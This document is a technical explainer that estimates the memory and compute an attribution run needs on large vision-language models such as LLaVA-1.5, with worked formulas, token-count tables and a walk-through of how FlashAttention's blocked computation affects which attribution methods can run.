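# The memory and compute cost of gradient and relevance attribution in large vision-language models

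## What an attribution method needs from a vision-language model

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to a given output. A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes text in reply, and the attribution is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. If a user asks what colour the bus is and the model answers "red", the heatmap marks the regions of the photograph that contributed to that answer. Many of these methods use derivatives, which measure how the score of "red" would respond to small changes in the input or inside the model. Others pass the score backward through the layers until it reaches the image. On models with billions of parameters, the memory and computing time required can limit which methods a researcher is able to run. These requirements depend mostly on which of the model's internal quantities the method has to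 read.

### From image to answer token

LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), first passes an image through a CLIP vision encoder, which takes an input of 336×336 pixels. The encoder cuts the image into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14×14 pixels, and computes one vector per patch, or 576 vectors in total. A two-layer network called the projector then maps each vector to the width that the language model uses for words. The projected vectors are the image tokens. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix W as its projector, so H = WZ, where Z is the encoder's features and H is the image tokens.

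The model places the image tokens before the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own vector), and the whole sequence enters the language decoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this for LLaVA, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) likewise describes how Qwen2.5-VL's patch vectors enter the decoder's context like the embedding of any other token. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 24 layers in its vision encoder and 32 in its decoder, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each decoder layer first applies attention, in which every position collects information from itself and the positions before it. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The vector that a position carries from layer to layer is its hidden state.

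After the last layer, the hidden state x at the final position yields a score, called a logit, for every token w in the vocabulary. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) writes the logit as x·U_w, the dot product of x with that token's output vector. If "red" has the highest logit, the model writes "red", and "red" is the answer token. Most of the methods are meant to explain the answer token's logit, which is a single number.

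The number of image tokens varies a lot between models. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor of LLaVA-1.5, uses up to five views of 576 tokens each, or 2,880 in all (Shin, Lim and colleagues, *Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Other models compress the image into fewer tokens. Google's Gemma 3 splits an 896×896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-VL's projector merges each 2×2 block of encoder features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Each token then covers 32×32 pixels, so an image of height h and width w takes ⌈h/32⌉ × ⌈w/32⌉ tokens (*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, 2026). A 1920×1080 screenshot at full resolution takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 tokens.

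Gemma 4 lets the user set the maximum number of tokens per image. Google's *Vision understanding* lists maximums of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120, and each token is the average of a 3×3 block of patches. (The counts in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* are a little lower, from 64 to 1,089, because they are the largest square grids that fit under each maximum.) One published Gemma 4 checkpoint had a default of 280, and lucianommartins proposed quadrupling it in *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, a request on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Two memory or compute figures for the same model can easily differ because of this setting alone.

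The image token also limits the resolution of the heatmap. One score covers 14×14 pixels in LLaVA-1.5 and 56×56 pixels in Gemma 3. A method can get finer resolution by propagating gradients through the vision encoder to the pixels, but it must then run the encoder's backward pass as well.

Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, so an attribution that stops at the decoder's input covers only one of the four routes from the image. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the other routes matter by recolouring an object either at the input or in the features added later. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers about the object, and recolouring the later features changed none. In the original DeepStack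 model, which introduced this design, recolouring the later features changed 63% of answers, and recolouring at the input changed 5%. The later features did affect Qwen3-VL-32B in a test of stripe orientation, where conflicting later features switched 81% of its answers when the input image was mildly blurred and 20% when it was sharp. Stopping at the input is therefore probably acceptable for Qwen3-VL on clean photographs, but not for the original DeepStack model.

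### The backward pass, and why generation leaves no record for it

A forward pass runs the model from image to logit. A backward pass starts from the answer token's logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer in reverse, which gives the derivative of the logit with respect to any quantity along the route. The chain rule needs values from the forward pass. If a layer multiplies two numbers a and v, the derivative of the logit with respect to a is v times its derivative with respect to the product, so v must still be in memory when the backward pass reaches that layer. A framework such as PyTorch keeps these values, called stored activations, in memory in addition to the model's weights. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, regard this storage as the main reason why gradient methods are hard to run in production.

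Attribution needs somewhat less memory and compute than training. It does not need derivatives for the weights, and when the weights are frozen, multiplying by a weight matrix does not require storing activations for the backward pass. Softmax, normalisation, non-linear functions and products of two activations still require stored values.

Ordinary text generation keeps none of this. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. To avoid recomputing the entire sequence on each pass, the decoder stores a key vector and a value vector for every layer and every earlier position. Each later position compares its own query vector with the keys to determine how much of each value to use. This key-value cache holds exactly what later tokens need from earlier positions. The model discards queries, attention weights and the intermediate results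 inside the small networks once the next step of the computation has used them. Generation code normally also switches off gradient recording, because the record would take up memory for derivatives that are never computed.

Attribution normally takes a second run of the model. To explain the word "red" in an answer, the researcher first lets the model generate the whole answer. The researcher then feeds the image, the question and the part of the answer before "red" through the model in one pass with gradient recording on, and starts the backward pass from the logit of "red". Since no position depends on later ones, this pass reproduces the original logit up to rounding.

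### The attention map and the gradient-weighted rule

Each layer runs several attention computations side by side, its heads. In every head the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q and K hold the queries and keys of all positions and d is the width of a head. Softmax turns each row into non-negative weights that sum to one, so row i of A holds the weights with which position i reads every position. With h heads and s positions, the attention map of a layer has h × s × s entries. The count follows the query heads. The Qwen models in the counting study of Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, have 32 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the key-value cache four times smaller and leaves 32 attention maps per layer.

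The attention gradient ∇A = ∂y/∂A, where y is the answer token's logit and A is the array of attention weights, has the same shape as A. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding attention weight increases.

Why not simply display A? A token can receive high attention without being important for the output, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, therefore weight the attention map by its gradient. For each layer they form

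Ā = E_h[(∇A ⊙ A)⁺],

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, ⁺ sets negative products to zero and E_h is the mean over heads. A relevance matrix R of size s × s starts as the identity, since each token at first contains only itself. Then, from the first layer to the last,

R ← R + ĀR.

The product ĀR accounts for mixing in earlier layers, because a position that attends to token 2 also receives what token 2 has already taken in from token 1. The old R stays in the sum because a layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Over L layers the rule multiplies out to (I + Ā_L)…(I + Ā_1), a sum over all paths by which information can travel from one position to another. The heatmap is the row of the final R for the position that predicts the answer token, restricted to the image tokens and reshaped into their grid. This rule is enough for a decoder with one joint sequence, though Chefer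 and colleagues give further rules for models that keep image and text in separate streams.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the sequence consist of an image token of the sky, an image token of the bus, and a last text token, from whose position the model predicts "red". There are two layers with two heads each. The text token's row of A and ∇A looks like this:

| Text token's row | sky | bus | text |
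|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1: attention | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, head 1: gradient | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, head 2: attention | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, head 2: gradient | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, both heads: attention | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Layer 2, both heads: gradient | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

In layer 1, the text token's products are (−0.2, 0.6, 0.1) in head 1 and (0, 0.2, 0.1) in head 2. Setting the negative value to zero and averaging the heads gives (0, 0.4, 0.1). For the bus token, suppose both heads have attention (0.5, 0.5) over sky and bus and gradients (0.4, 0.8), so the products are (0.2, 0.4). The sky token can attend only to itself, and its gradient here is zero. After adding the identity, R has the rows (1, 0, 0) for sky, (0.2, 1.4, 0) for bus and (0, 0.4, 1.1) for text.

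In layer 2 the text token's row of Ā is (0.1, 0.5, 0.2). The other rows are zero, and in a last layer they always are, because nothing reads those positions afterwards. The text row of ĀR is

0.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.2, 1.4, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0.4, 1.1) = (0.2, 0.78, 0.22),

and adding the old row gives (0.2, 1.18, 1.32). The bus scores 1.18 and the sky 0.2, half of which came by way of the bus token. The raw attention weights point the other way, since the text token reads the sky about twice as strongly as the bus in both layers.

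Variants of the rule change its details and sometimes the memory or compute it needs. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), an earlier method from Chefer and colleagues, uses a relevance score for each attention weight in place of A, which requires an extra propagation through the network. Sengupta and colleagues adapted the 2021 rule to decoders. They add the identity to each layer's map, rescale the rows to sum to one and multiply together only the maps from the last K layers, so no maps or gradients are needed from earlier layers. They also define the gradient using a cross-entropy loss. Taken literally, this requires a change of sign, since a positive loss gradient marks attention that makes the answer less likely.

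### Sorting the methods by what they read

The gradient-weighted rule needs A and ∇A from every layer it covers. Other methods get by with less.

| What the method reads | Methods | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Attention rollout | None |
| Attention maps and their gradients | Gradient-weighted attention | One |
| Hidden states and their gradients | Grad-CAM | One, down to the chosen layer |
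| Gradients at the input | Input×gradient, relevance propagation | One |
| Gradients at the input | Integrated gradients | One per sample |
| Outputs | Forward-only methods | None |

Attention rollout adds the identity to each layer's head-averaged map, rescales the rows and multiplies the resulting maps across layers. On the toy example it gives the sky 0.45 and the bus 0.17. It would give the same values when explaining why the model did not write "blue", because the calculation does not depend on the predicted word. Arras and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison partly for this reason and partly because earlier studies had found them inferior. Rollout needs no backward pass, but it still needs every full attention map, and the fast attention routines that large models normally use never write those maps to memory.

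Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks. When applied to hidden states, it averages the gradient of each vector component over the image tokens and uses the averages as weights. Each image token's score is the positive part of the weighted sum of its components. This requires hidden states from only one layer, but in a decoder they cannot be the output of the last layer, where the image positions have zero gradient. Methods called Grad-CAM can differ in memory and compute use. The Grad-CAM baseline of Chefer and colleagues works on the heads of the last attention map, so it needs that map and its gradient.

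Input×gradient takes the dot product of each input token's vector with the gradient at that token. It requires a backward pass through every attention layer but doesn't need to read the attention maps. Arras and colleagues caution that a plain gradient explains the logit's sensitivity to slight changes, not the logit itself. Relevance propagation addresses this by dividing the logit among the inputs so that the shares in each layer add up to the logit, biases aside. It is in the same row of the table as input×gradient because Arras and colleagues show that multiplying the input by a modified gradient gives the same result. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank baseline and the real image, so the number of backward passes grows with the number of inputs in the series.

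Forward-only methods, such as AtMan (Deiseroth and colleagues), change the input or the model's attention to it and compare the outputs. They don't need stored activations, but they run repeated forward passes, up to one for each token they test.

The number of passes doesn't capture most of these differences. Arras and colleagues compare several methods, including plain gradients, input×gradient and two forms of relevance propagation. These methods all need about the same number of passes, and they expect time and memory to vary with the implementation. Gradient-weighted attention also takes one forward and one backward pass, but it must hold two sets of h × s × s entries per layer in memory, which an input-gradient method doesn't need.

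## Estimating memory and compute before a run

A researcher can estimate the memory and computing time of an attribution run before loading the model. The estimate requires the length of the input and a few numbers from the model's configuration. The formulas below use these symbols:

- P: the number of parameters
- L: the number of decoder layers
- h: the number of query heads per layer
- D: the width of a hidden state
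- F: the inner width of the small network in each layer
- s: the number of positions in the sequence
- b: the bytes per number, which is 2 in the usual 16-bit formats

One gigabyte (GB) means 10⁹ bytes.

### Memory, term by term

| What occupies memory | Bytes | Which runs need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | b × P | All |
| Parameter gradients | b × P | Training |
| Attention maps | b × L × h × s² | Backward passes with eager attention, and any method that reads the maps |
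| Attention gradients | b × L × h × s² | Gradient-weighted attention |
| Other stored activations | b × L × s × (5D + 3F) | All runs with a backward pass |

Eager attention is the plain implementation, which writes the full attention map to memory. The last three terms are for a single input, so processing two at once doubles them.

**Weights.** Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, the configuration file for LLaVA-1.5-7B, specifies 16-bit weights and a limit of 4,096 positions, but not the decoder's number of layers or heads. The software fills these in with the defaults for the Llama family, which Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation lists as 32 layers, 32 heads, a hidden size D of 4,096 and a feed-forward size F of 11,008. Each layer has four D × D attention matrices and three D × F feed-forward matrices, which together contain 202 million weights. With 32 layers and two vocabulary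 tables, the decoder has 6.74 billion parameters. The vision encoder and projector bring the total to 7.06 billion, or 14.1 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

Attribution doesn't use parameter gradients, but PyTorch computes them by default because it treats weights as trainable. A standard backward pass then keeps one gradient per weight, which takes another 14.1 GB for this model. PyTorch also stores the input of every weight matrix, which adds at least 6 GB at 4,096 positions. Freezing the weights avoids both uses of memory, but the researcher must then explicitly turn on gradients for the image tokens, because otherwise PyTorch records nothing to differentiate.

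**Stored activations.** In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) calculated that a standard transformer layer stores 34sD + 5hs² bytes per sequence when training with 16-bit numbers. The 5hs² term is five bytes for each entry of the attention map. Two of these bytes store the softmax output, which is the map itself. The other three are for dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training and is turned off for attribution.

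The first part of their count also shrinks when the weights are frozen, because much of it consists of inputs to weight matrices. Each layer of LLaVA's decoder must then keep the inputs of its two normalisations and the queries, keys and values, five arrays of width D in total. The layer's small network computes two vectors of width F, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the two entry by entry. The backward pass needs both factors of that product and the input of the non-linear function, so the layer also keeps three arrays of width F. This gives the 5D + 3F in the table, or 3.4 MB per position over all 32 layers.

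**Attention maps.** When a user requests attention weights, the software returns one array per layer with the shape batch × heads × positions × positions, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*. Two features of current decoders don't make these arrays smaller, although they might seem to.

In many models, several query heads share each set of keys and values. This shrinks the key-value cache but not the number of attention maps, because each query head still computes its own softmax. At 4,096 positions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's cache takes 2.1 GB. If groups of four query heads shared their keys and values, the cache would take 0.5 GB, but the attention maps would still take 34 GB.

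The other feature is causal masking, which prevents each position from attending to later ones, so nearly half of each map consists of zeros. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that eager attention computes a score for every pair of positions, then adds minus infinity to the masked ones, which the softmax turns into zeros. These zeros take up as much memory as any other values, about 17 of the 34 GB at 4,096 positions. Decoders with sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to the most recent ones, have even more zeros in their maps, but eager attention still stores the full square in a single pass over the whole sequence.

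### The same decoder at three lengths

A LLaVA-1.5 input with 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens has 640 positions. The attention maps then take

32 layers × 32 heads × 640² entries × 2 bytes = 0.84 GB,

which is small next to the weights. At 4,096 positions, the model's limit, the sequence is 6.4 times longer and the maps are 41 times larger, at 34.4 GB. LLaVA-1.5 can't read 16,384 positions, but newer models can, and in a decoder of the same shape the maps would take 550 GB. Attention gradients double each of these figures.

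At 4,096 positions, the weights, maps and attention gradients add up to 83 GB. The larger version of the NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB. But many GPU tools report memory in binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, and in that unit the sum is 77, so the sum alone doesn't prove that the run will fail.

The numerical format of the softmax matters much more. Eager attention code commonly computes the softmax in 32-bit numbers for accuracy, then converts the result to 16 bits. In a run without gradients, the 32-bit array exists for one layer at a time and takes 2.1 GB at 4,096 positions. In a run with gradients, the framework keeps this array for every layer because the derivative of the softmax depends on its output. It also keeps the 16-bit copy, which the next multiplication needs. Each entry of the map then takes six bytes instead of two, not counting any attention gradients.

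These arrays don't all reach their full size at the same time. At the start of the backward pass, memory contains the weights, both copies of every map and the other stored activations. As the pass moves from the last layer to the first, the framework frees each layer's 32-bit map and other activations once it has used them. Meanwhile, the attention gradients accumulate, and the method keeps the 16-bit maps because it must multiply them by the gradients. At the end, the weights, 16-bit maps and attention gradients remain.

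| In GB | 640 positions | 4,096 positions | 16,384 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Attention maps, 16-bit | 0.84 | 34.4 | 550 |
| Softmax outputs, 32-bit | 1.7 | 68.7 | 1,100 |
| Other stored activations | 2.2 | 14.0 | 56 |
| Attention gradients | 0.84 | 34.4 | 550 |
| **Total at the start of the backward pass** | **18.8** | **131** | **1,720** |
| **Total at the end** | **15.8** | **83** | **1,114** |

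With a 32-bit softmax, memory peaks at the start. At 4,096 positions that peak is 131 GB, well beyond an 80 GB card in either unit. With a 16-bit softmax, memory would be 63 GB at the start and would peak at 83 GB at the end.

Solving the formula for s gives the longest sequence that fits. With a 32-bit softmax, an 80 GB card can hold about 3,000 positions for this decoder, and a 24 GB card about 1,000. LLaVA-1.5 with one image and a short question fits on the 24 GB card. A LLaVA-NeXT input with the maximum of 2,880 image tokens barely fits on the 80 GB card if the decoder has the same shape.

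At 4,096 positions, the weights and stored activations other than the attention maps take up only 28 GB. A method that doesn't read the maps can keep its memory use close to 28 GB with a fused attention kernel such as FlashAttention, which never stores them.

### Counting operations

A forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per position, so a model with P weights needs about 2 × P × s operations for s positions. For LLaVA's decoder at 640 positions, that is 2 × 6.74 billion × 640, or 8.6 trillion. This figure is a few percent too high because looking up an input token's vector requires no multiplication and the final vocabulary matrix is needed only at the answer position. The vision encoder adds about 0.35 trillion operations.

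The backward pass computes up to two derivatives at each weight matrix W. If the layer computes y = Wx and g is the derivative of the answer token's logit with respect to y, then the derivative with respect to x is Wᵀg, which takes as many operations to compute as Wx. Training also requires the derivative with respect to W, gxᵀ, which takes the same number of operations again. A backward pass therefore takes about 2Ps operations with frozen weights and about 4Ps in training. Including the forward pass, attribution takes about 4Ps operations and a training step takes about 6Ps.

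These formulas leave out the products inside attention, which involve no weights. Computing QKᵀ takes 2s²D operations per layer, and multiplying the attention map by the values takes the same, so the forward pass needs an extra 4LDs² in total. The backward pass takes twice that even with frozen weights, because both factors of each product are activations and both need derivatives. The full estimate for one attribution is

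4Ps + 12LDs².

In LLaVA's decoder, the quadratic term adds 4% to the rest of the computation at 640 positions and 24% at 4,096, and equals the rest at about 17,000. It therefore hardly matters for a single ordinary photograph but accounts for most of the computation for long videos.

Integrated gradients repeats the forward and backward pass for every input in its series. With 50 steps the estimates, in trillions of operations, are:

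| Positions | Forward pass only | One forward and backward pass | Integrated gradients, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 8.8 | 17.9 | 895 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 137 | 6,840 |
| 16,384 | 362 | 864 | 43,200 |

On hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, a single forward and backward pass would take 0.2 seconds at 640 positions and 1.4 seconds at 4,096. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 9 and 68 seconds at those lengths, and about seven minutes at 16,384 positions. Each time is for one answer token. Running the 50 steps one after another doesn't increase memory, but batching them to save time multiplies every memory term except the weights.

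The same arithmetic works for forward-only methods. Masking each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens in turn takes 576 forward passes plus one on the unchanged input, or about 5,100 trillion operations. That is roughly 285 times the compute of a single forward and backward pass, and nearly six times that of integrated gradients. Masking larger regions of the image takes fewer passes but produces a coarser heatmap.

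Real runs take longer than these estimates because no GPU computes at its peak rate for a whole run. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s with carefully optimised software and reached 54.2% of the hardware's peak. Eager attention on a single input will usually reach a smaller share of peak, because the GPU spends much of its time moving large attention maps in and out of memory.

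Comparing the two estimates shows which resource runs out first. At 4,096 positions, gradient-weighted attention takes a second or two on one GPU, which would be acceptable for most research, but it needs more memory than that GPU has. Integrated gradients with a fused attention kernel fits easily on an 80 GB card but takes 50 times as long, so time is the limiting resource.

### How images and video fill the sequence

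The number of positions depends mostly on the image. The table below combines each model's image token count, without text tokens, with a decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B's shape, so only the sequence length changes. The models' actual decoders have different numbers of layers and heads, and their figures scale with the product of the two.

| Input | Image tokens | Attention maps, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, one image | 256 | 0.13 GB |
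| LLaVA-1.5, one image | 576 | 0.68 GB |
| Gemma 4, one image at the highest setting | 1,120 | 2.6 GB |
| Qwen3-VL, one 1920×1080 screenshot | 2,040 | 8.5 GB |
| LLaVA-NeXT, one image in five views | 2,880 | 17 GB |
| Gemma 4, 60 video frames at the lowest setting | 4,200 | 36 GB |
| Qwen3-VL, four 1920×1080 screenshots | 8,160 | 136 GB |
| Gemma 4, 60 video frames at 280 tokens each | 16,800 | 578 GB |

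The video rows assume one frame per second from a one-minute clip, with each frame entered as a separate image.

In a model that processes images at their original resolution, doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of tokens and makes the attention maps 16 times larger. Conversely, shrinking the screenshot to 960×540 leaves Qwen3-VL with 510 tokens and reduces the maps from 8.5 GB to 0.5 GB. However, the model may then be unable to read small text and may give a different answer, in which case the attribution explains the wrong output.

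Memory use grows in steps for models that tile their images. One LLaVA configuration on Hugging Face allows layouts such as 672×672 and 1008×336 pixels. The 672×672 layout has four tiles of 336×336, and adding a reduced view of the whole image gives the five views in the table. This configuration's decoder is larger than the one in the table, with 40 layers of 40 heads each, so its attention maps take 56% more memory for the same number of positions.

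Attention maps grow with the square of the number of tokens, because they hold a weight for every pair of positions. Four screenshots have four times as many tokens as one, so their maps are 16 times as large. If the question concerns only one image, running it alone takes much less memory and compute, though the model may answer differently without the others.

The position count should come from the prepared input, after the software has replaced the image placeholder with image tokens, because rules of thumb can be too rough. The LLaVA documentation on Hugging Face gives "around 500 tokens per image", and using 500 instead of 576 underestimates the size of the image part of the attention maps by a quarter.

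If a method propagates through the vision encoder, the memory estimate must include the encoder's attention maps. In LLaVA-1.5, these take only about 0.26 GB, for 24 layers with 16 heads each and 577 positions (the patches and one summary token). In models that compress the image after encoding, the encoder's maps can be larger than the decoder's. In Gemma 3, each encoder head's map covers all 4,096 patches and has 256 times as many entries as the image part of a decoder head's map.

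### Measuring the peak

A short test on real hardware can catch costs that the formulas miss. The PyTorch function `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` returns the largest amount of GPU memory that PyTorch's arrays have occupied. The researcher resets this counter after loading the model, runs one attribution and reads the value. Resetting and reading the counter separately for the forward and backward passes also shows which has the higher peak. For timing, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish before each reading of the clock, at the start and at the end, because PyTorch sends work to the GPU without waiting for it to complete. The timing should exclude the first run, which includes one-time setup.

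Testing at three short lengths is enough to predict a long run. The peak follows roughly

peak = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s²,

and three measurements determine the three constants. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with eager attention and a 32-bit softmax, the formulas predict c₀ = 14.1 GB, c₁ = 3.4 MB and c₂ = 6,144 bytes, which is six bytes for each of the 1,024 maps. The expected peaks are 17.5 GB at 512 positions, 24 GB at 1,024 and 47 GB at 2,048. If the measured c₂ is close to zero, the model is not storing attention maps at all, and a method that needs them will fail. A c₀ near 28 GB is a sign that the weights are still trainable.

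Some published measurements come from text-only models. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, propagated a loss back to the attention maps of four language models to find out which heads help in translating ambiguous words. Their largest model was EuroLLM 9B, which has 42 layers with 32 heads and ran in 16-bit on an 80 GB H100. They measured peaks with the PyTorch function above:

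| EuroLLM 9B | Inputs at once | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation without gradients | 2 | 24.2–33.7 GB |
| Gradients of the attention maps | 1 | 51.1–73.7 GB |

Across the 14 datasets, the gradient runs used 2.1 to 2.3 times as much memory as the evaluations, at half the batch size. The weights took up about 17 GB in both cases. On the dataset with the highest peak, everything else took about 17 GB in evaluation and 57 GB with gradients. Running time changed much less, with the gradient runs taking 0.85 to 1.7 times as long. These times are only a rough test of the operation formula, because the batch sizes differed and each example included several incorrect translations as well as the correct one.

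The sequence limit in these runs was 4,096 positions. At that length, EuroLLM 9B's attention maps and attention gradients would take 90 GB by the formula, so the inputs must have been shorter. The longest input in a dataset determines peak memory, so it is the one to test before starting a long job.

Units can also cause a mismatch between estimated and measured memory. In a test with short sentences, Maka and colleagues report a peak of 3.1 GB for evaluating EuroLLM 1.7B. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take about 3.4 GB, or 3.2 binary gigabytes. Their figures are probably in binary gigabytes, since rounding in the 1.7 billion parameter count could explain the remaining difference. Figures in binary gigabytes are about 7% lower than the same amounts in decimal gigabytes.

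Measured peaks can be higher than the formula for several other reasons:

- The backward pass through a softmax creates temporary 32-bit arrays the size of one layer's maps. Two of them take 4.3 GB in LLaVA's decoder at 4,096 positions.
- Normalisation layers often compute in 32 bits too, which raises c₁ by about 15%.
- Some code computes logits at every position, although attribution needs them at only one. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and 32-bit logits, that adds 4.1 GB at 4,096 positions.

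The card can also run out of memory while PyTorch's counter is still below the card's capacity. The counter covers only PyTorch's own arrays, and the GPU driver and other libraries need memory as well. PyTorch also keeps freed memory for reuse, and this reserve can break up into pieces too small for the next large array. A single layer's 32-bit map takes 2.1 GB at 4,096 positions and must fit into one contiguous block. Leaving several gigabytes free is sensible even when the estimated peak is below the card's capacity. The measured peak can be lower than the formula's estimate, most often because the code uses gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations during the backward pass instead of storing them.

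## Choosing an attention implementation that the method can use

With eager attention, LLaVA-1.5-7B stores 34 GB of attention maps at 4,096 positions. A fused attention kernel such as FlashAttention avoids storing them and gives the same answer up to rounding. A researcher can usually switch between the two implementations with one setting, but that setting determines which attribution methods will run.

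### How FlashAttention avoids storing the map

A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster on-chip memory next to its arithmetic units. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of main memory, which it reads at 1.5–2 TB per second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, with a bandwidth of about 19 TB per second, according to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022).

Eager attention computes the scores S = QKᵀ/√d, writes them to main memory, and reads them back to compute the attention map A = softmax(S). It then writes A to main memory and reads it back to compute the output O = AV, where V holds the values.

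FlashAttention instead splits Q, K and V into blocks that fit on the chip. In the second version of the kernel, which Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, describes, a block typically covers 64 or 128 positions. For each block of queries, the kernel works through the keys and values one block at a time. The softmax makes this difficult, because each attention weight is an exponential divided by the sum of all exponentials in its row, and that sum isn't available until the last block. The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each row:

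- m, the largest score so far, which it subtracts from every score so that the exponentials don't overflow
- ℓ, the sum of exp(score − m) so far
- the unnormalised output, which is the sum of exp(score − m) × value so far

If a new block contains a score larger than m, the kernel updates m and multiplies ℓ and the output by exp(old m − new m) before adding the new terms. After the last block, it divides the output by ℓ.

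Suppose a row has four positions with scores 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, which are the logarithms of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The values are single numbers, 10, 20, 0 and 5, and each block holds two positions.

| | m | ℓ | Unnormalised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 0.69 | 1.5 | 25 |
| After rescaling to the new m | 1.39 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| After the second block | 1.39 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

The output is 17.5 / 2.5 = 7. The full softmax gives the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and therefore the same output.

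For the backward pass, the kernel saves the output O and one number per row, L = m + ln ℓ, which is 2.30 in the example. It can then recompute any attention weight as exp(score − L), so the first weight is exp(0 − 2.30) = 0.1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4,096 positions, the L values for all layers and heads take 17 MB as 32-bit numbers. The saved outputs take another 1.1 GB, which raises the estimate for a run with a fused kernel from 28 to about 29 GB.

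Rebuilding the weights takes extra operations but still saves time. Dao and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass through attention in GPT-2 medium on an A100, using a batch of 64 inputs of 1,024 positions each. FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention, but it moved 4.4 GB to and from the GPU's main memory instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

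### The attention gradient inside the backward pass

The backward pass through an attention layer starts from G = ∂y/∂O, the derivative of the answer token's logit y with respect to the attention output. Since O = AV, the chain rule gives the attention gradient directly:

∇A = GVᵀ.

Each entry is the dot product of one row of G with one value vector. Eager attention writes the whole matrix to main memory. The fused kernel computes it in blocks, and for each pair of a query block and a key block it does the following:

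1. It recomputes the scores from Q and K and rebuilds the block of A using L.
2. It multiplies G by Vᵀ, which gives the block of ∇A.
3. It computes the gradient of the scores, A ⊙ (∇A − D), where D holds one number per row, the dot product of that row of G with the same row of O.
4. It adds the block's contribution to the gradients of Q, K and V, and discards A and ∇A.

The kernel holds both factors of the gradient-weighted rule on the chip together, one block at a time, but it returns only the gradients of Q, K and V. Gradient-weighted attention therefore can't use the kernel without modification. The gradients that reach the image tokens are still the same as with eager attention, up to rounding.

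If G is 0.2 in the four-position example, the attention gradient is (2, 4, 0, 1) and its product with the attention weights is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0.4). These products sum to 1.4, which is D = 0.2 × 7. The kernel therefore already computes the row sums of A ⊙ ∇A. But the row sums aren't enough, because a heatmap needs the individual entries and the rule sets negative entries to zero before summing.

The kernel also changes the operation count from the previous section. Its forward pass takes two matrix multiplications and its backward pass takes five, one of which recomputes the scores. This recomputation raises the quadratic term for one attribution from 12LDs² to 14LDs². But the kernel skips the blocks that causal masking would set to zero, which are nearly half of all blocks in a long sequence, so the term falls to about 7LDs².

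### Which methods can use a fused kernel

| Method | With a fused kernel |
|---|---|
| Input×gradient, integrated gradients | Works |
| Grad-CAM on hidden states | Works |
| Relevance propagation | Works if its rules only change gradients outside the kernel |
| Forward-only methods that change the image | Works |
| Forward-only methods that change attention | Works if the kernel accepts the mask they need |
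| Attention rollout | Fails, because it needs the maps |
| Gradient-weighted attention, Grad-CAM on an attention map | Fails, because it needs the maps and their gradients |

Attention implementations differ in the masks they accept. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `flash_attention_2` option accepts a padding mask, which marks whole tokens to ignore. This mask can hide an image token from every other position, but not from the answer position alone. The `sdpa` option uses PyTorch's built-in function for scaled dot product attention and accepts a separate mask value for each pair of positions. A numerical mask is added to the attention scores, so it can weaken attention as well as block it. Adding −0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.5, to a token's scores halves its weight relative to the other tokens.

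FlashAttention doesn't support 32-bit numbers, so a researcher who wants to run the whole attribution in 32 bits needs SDPA or eager attention.

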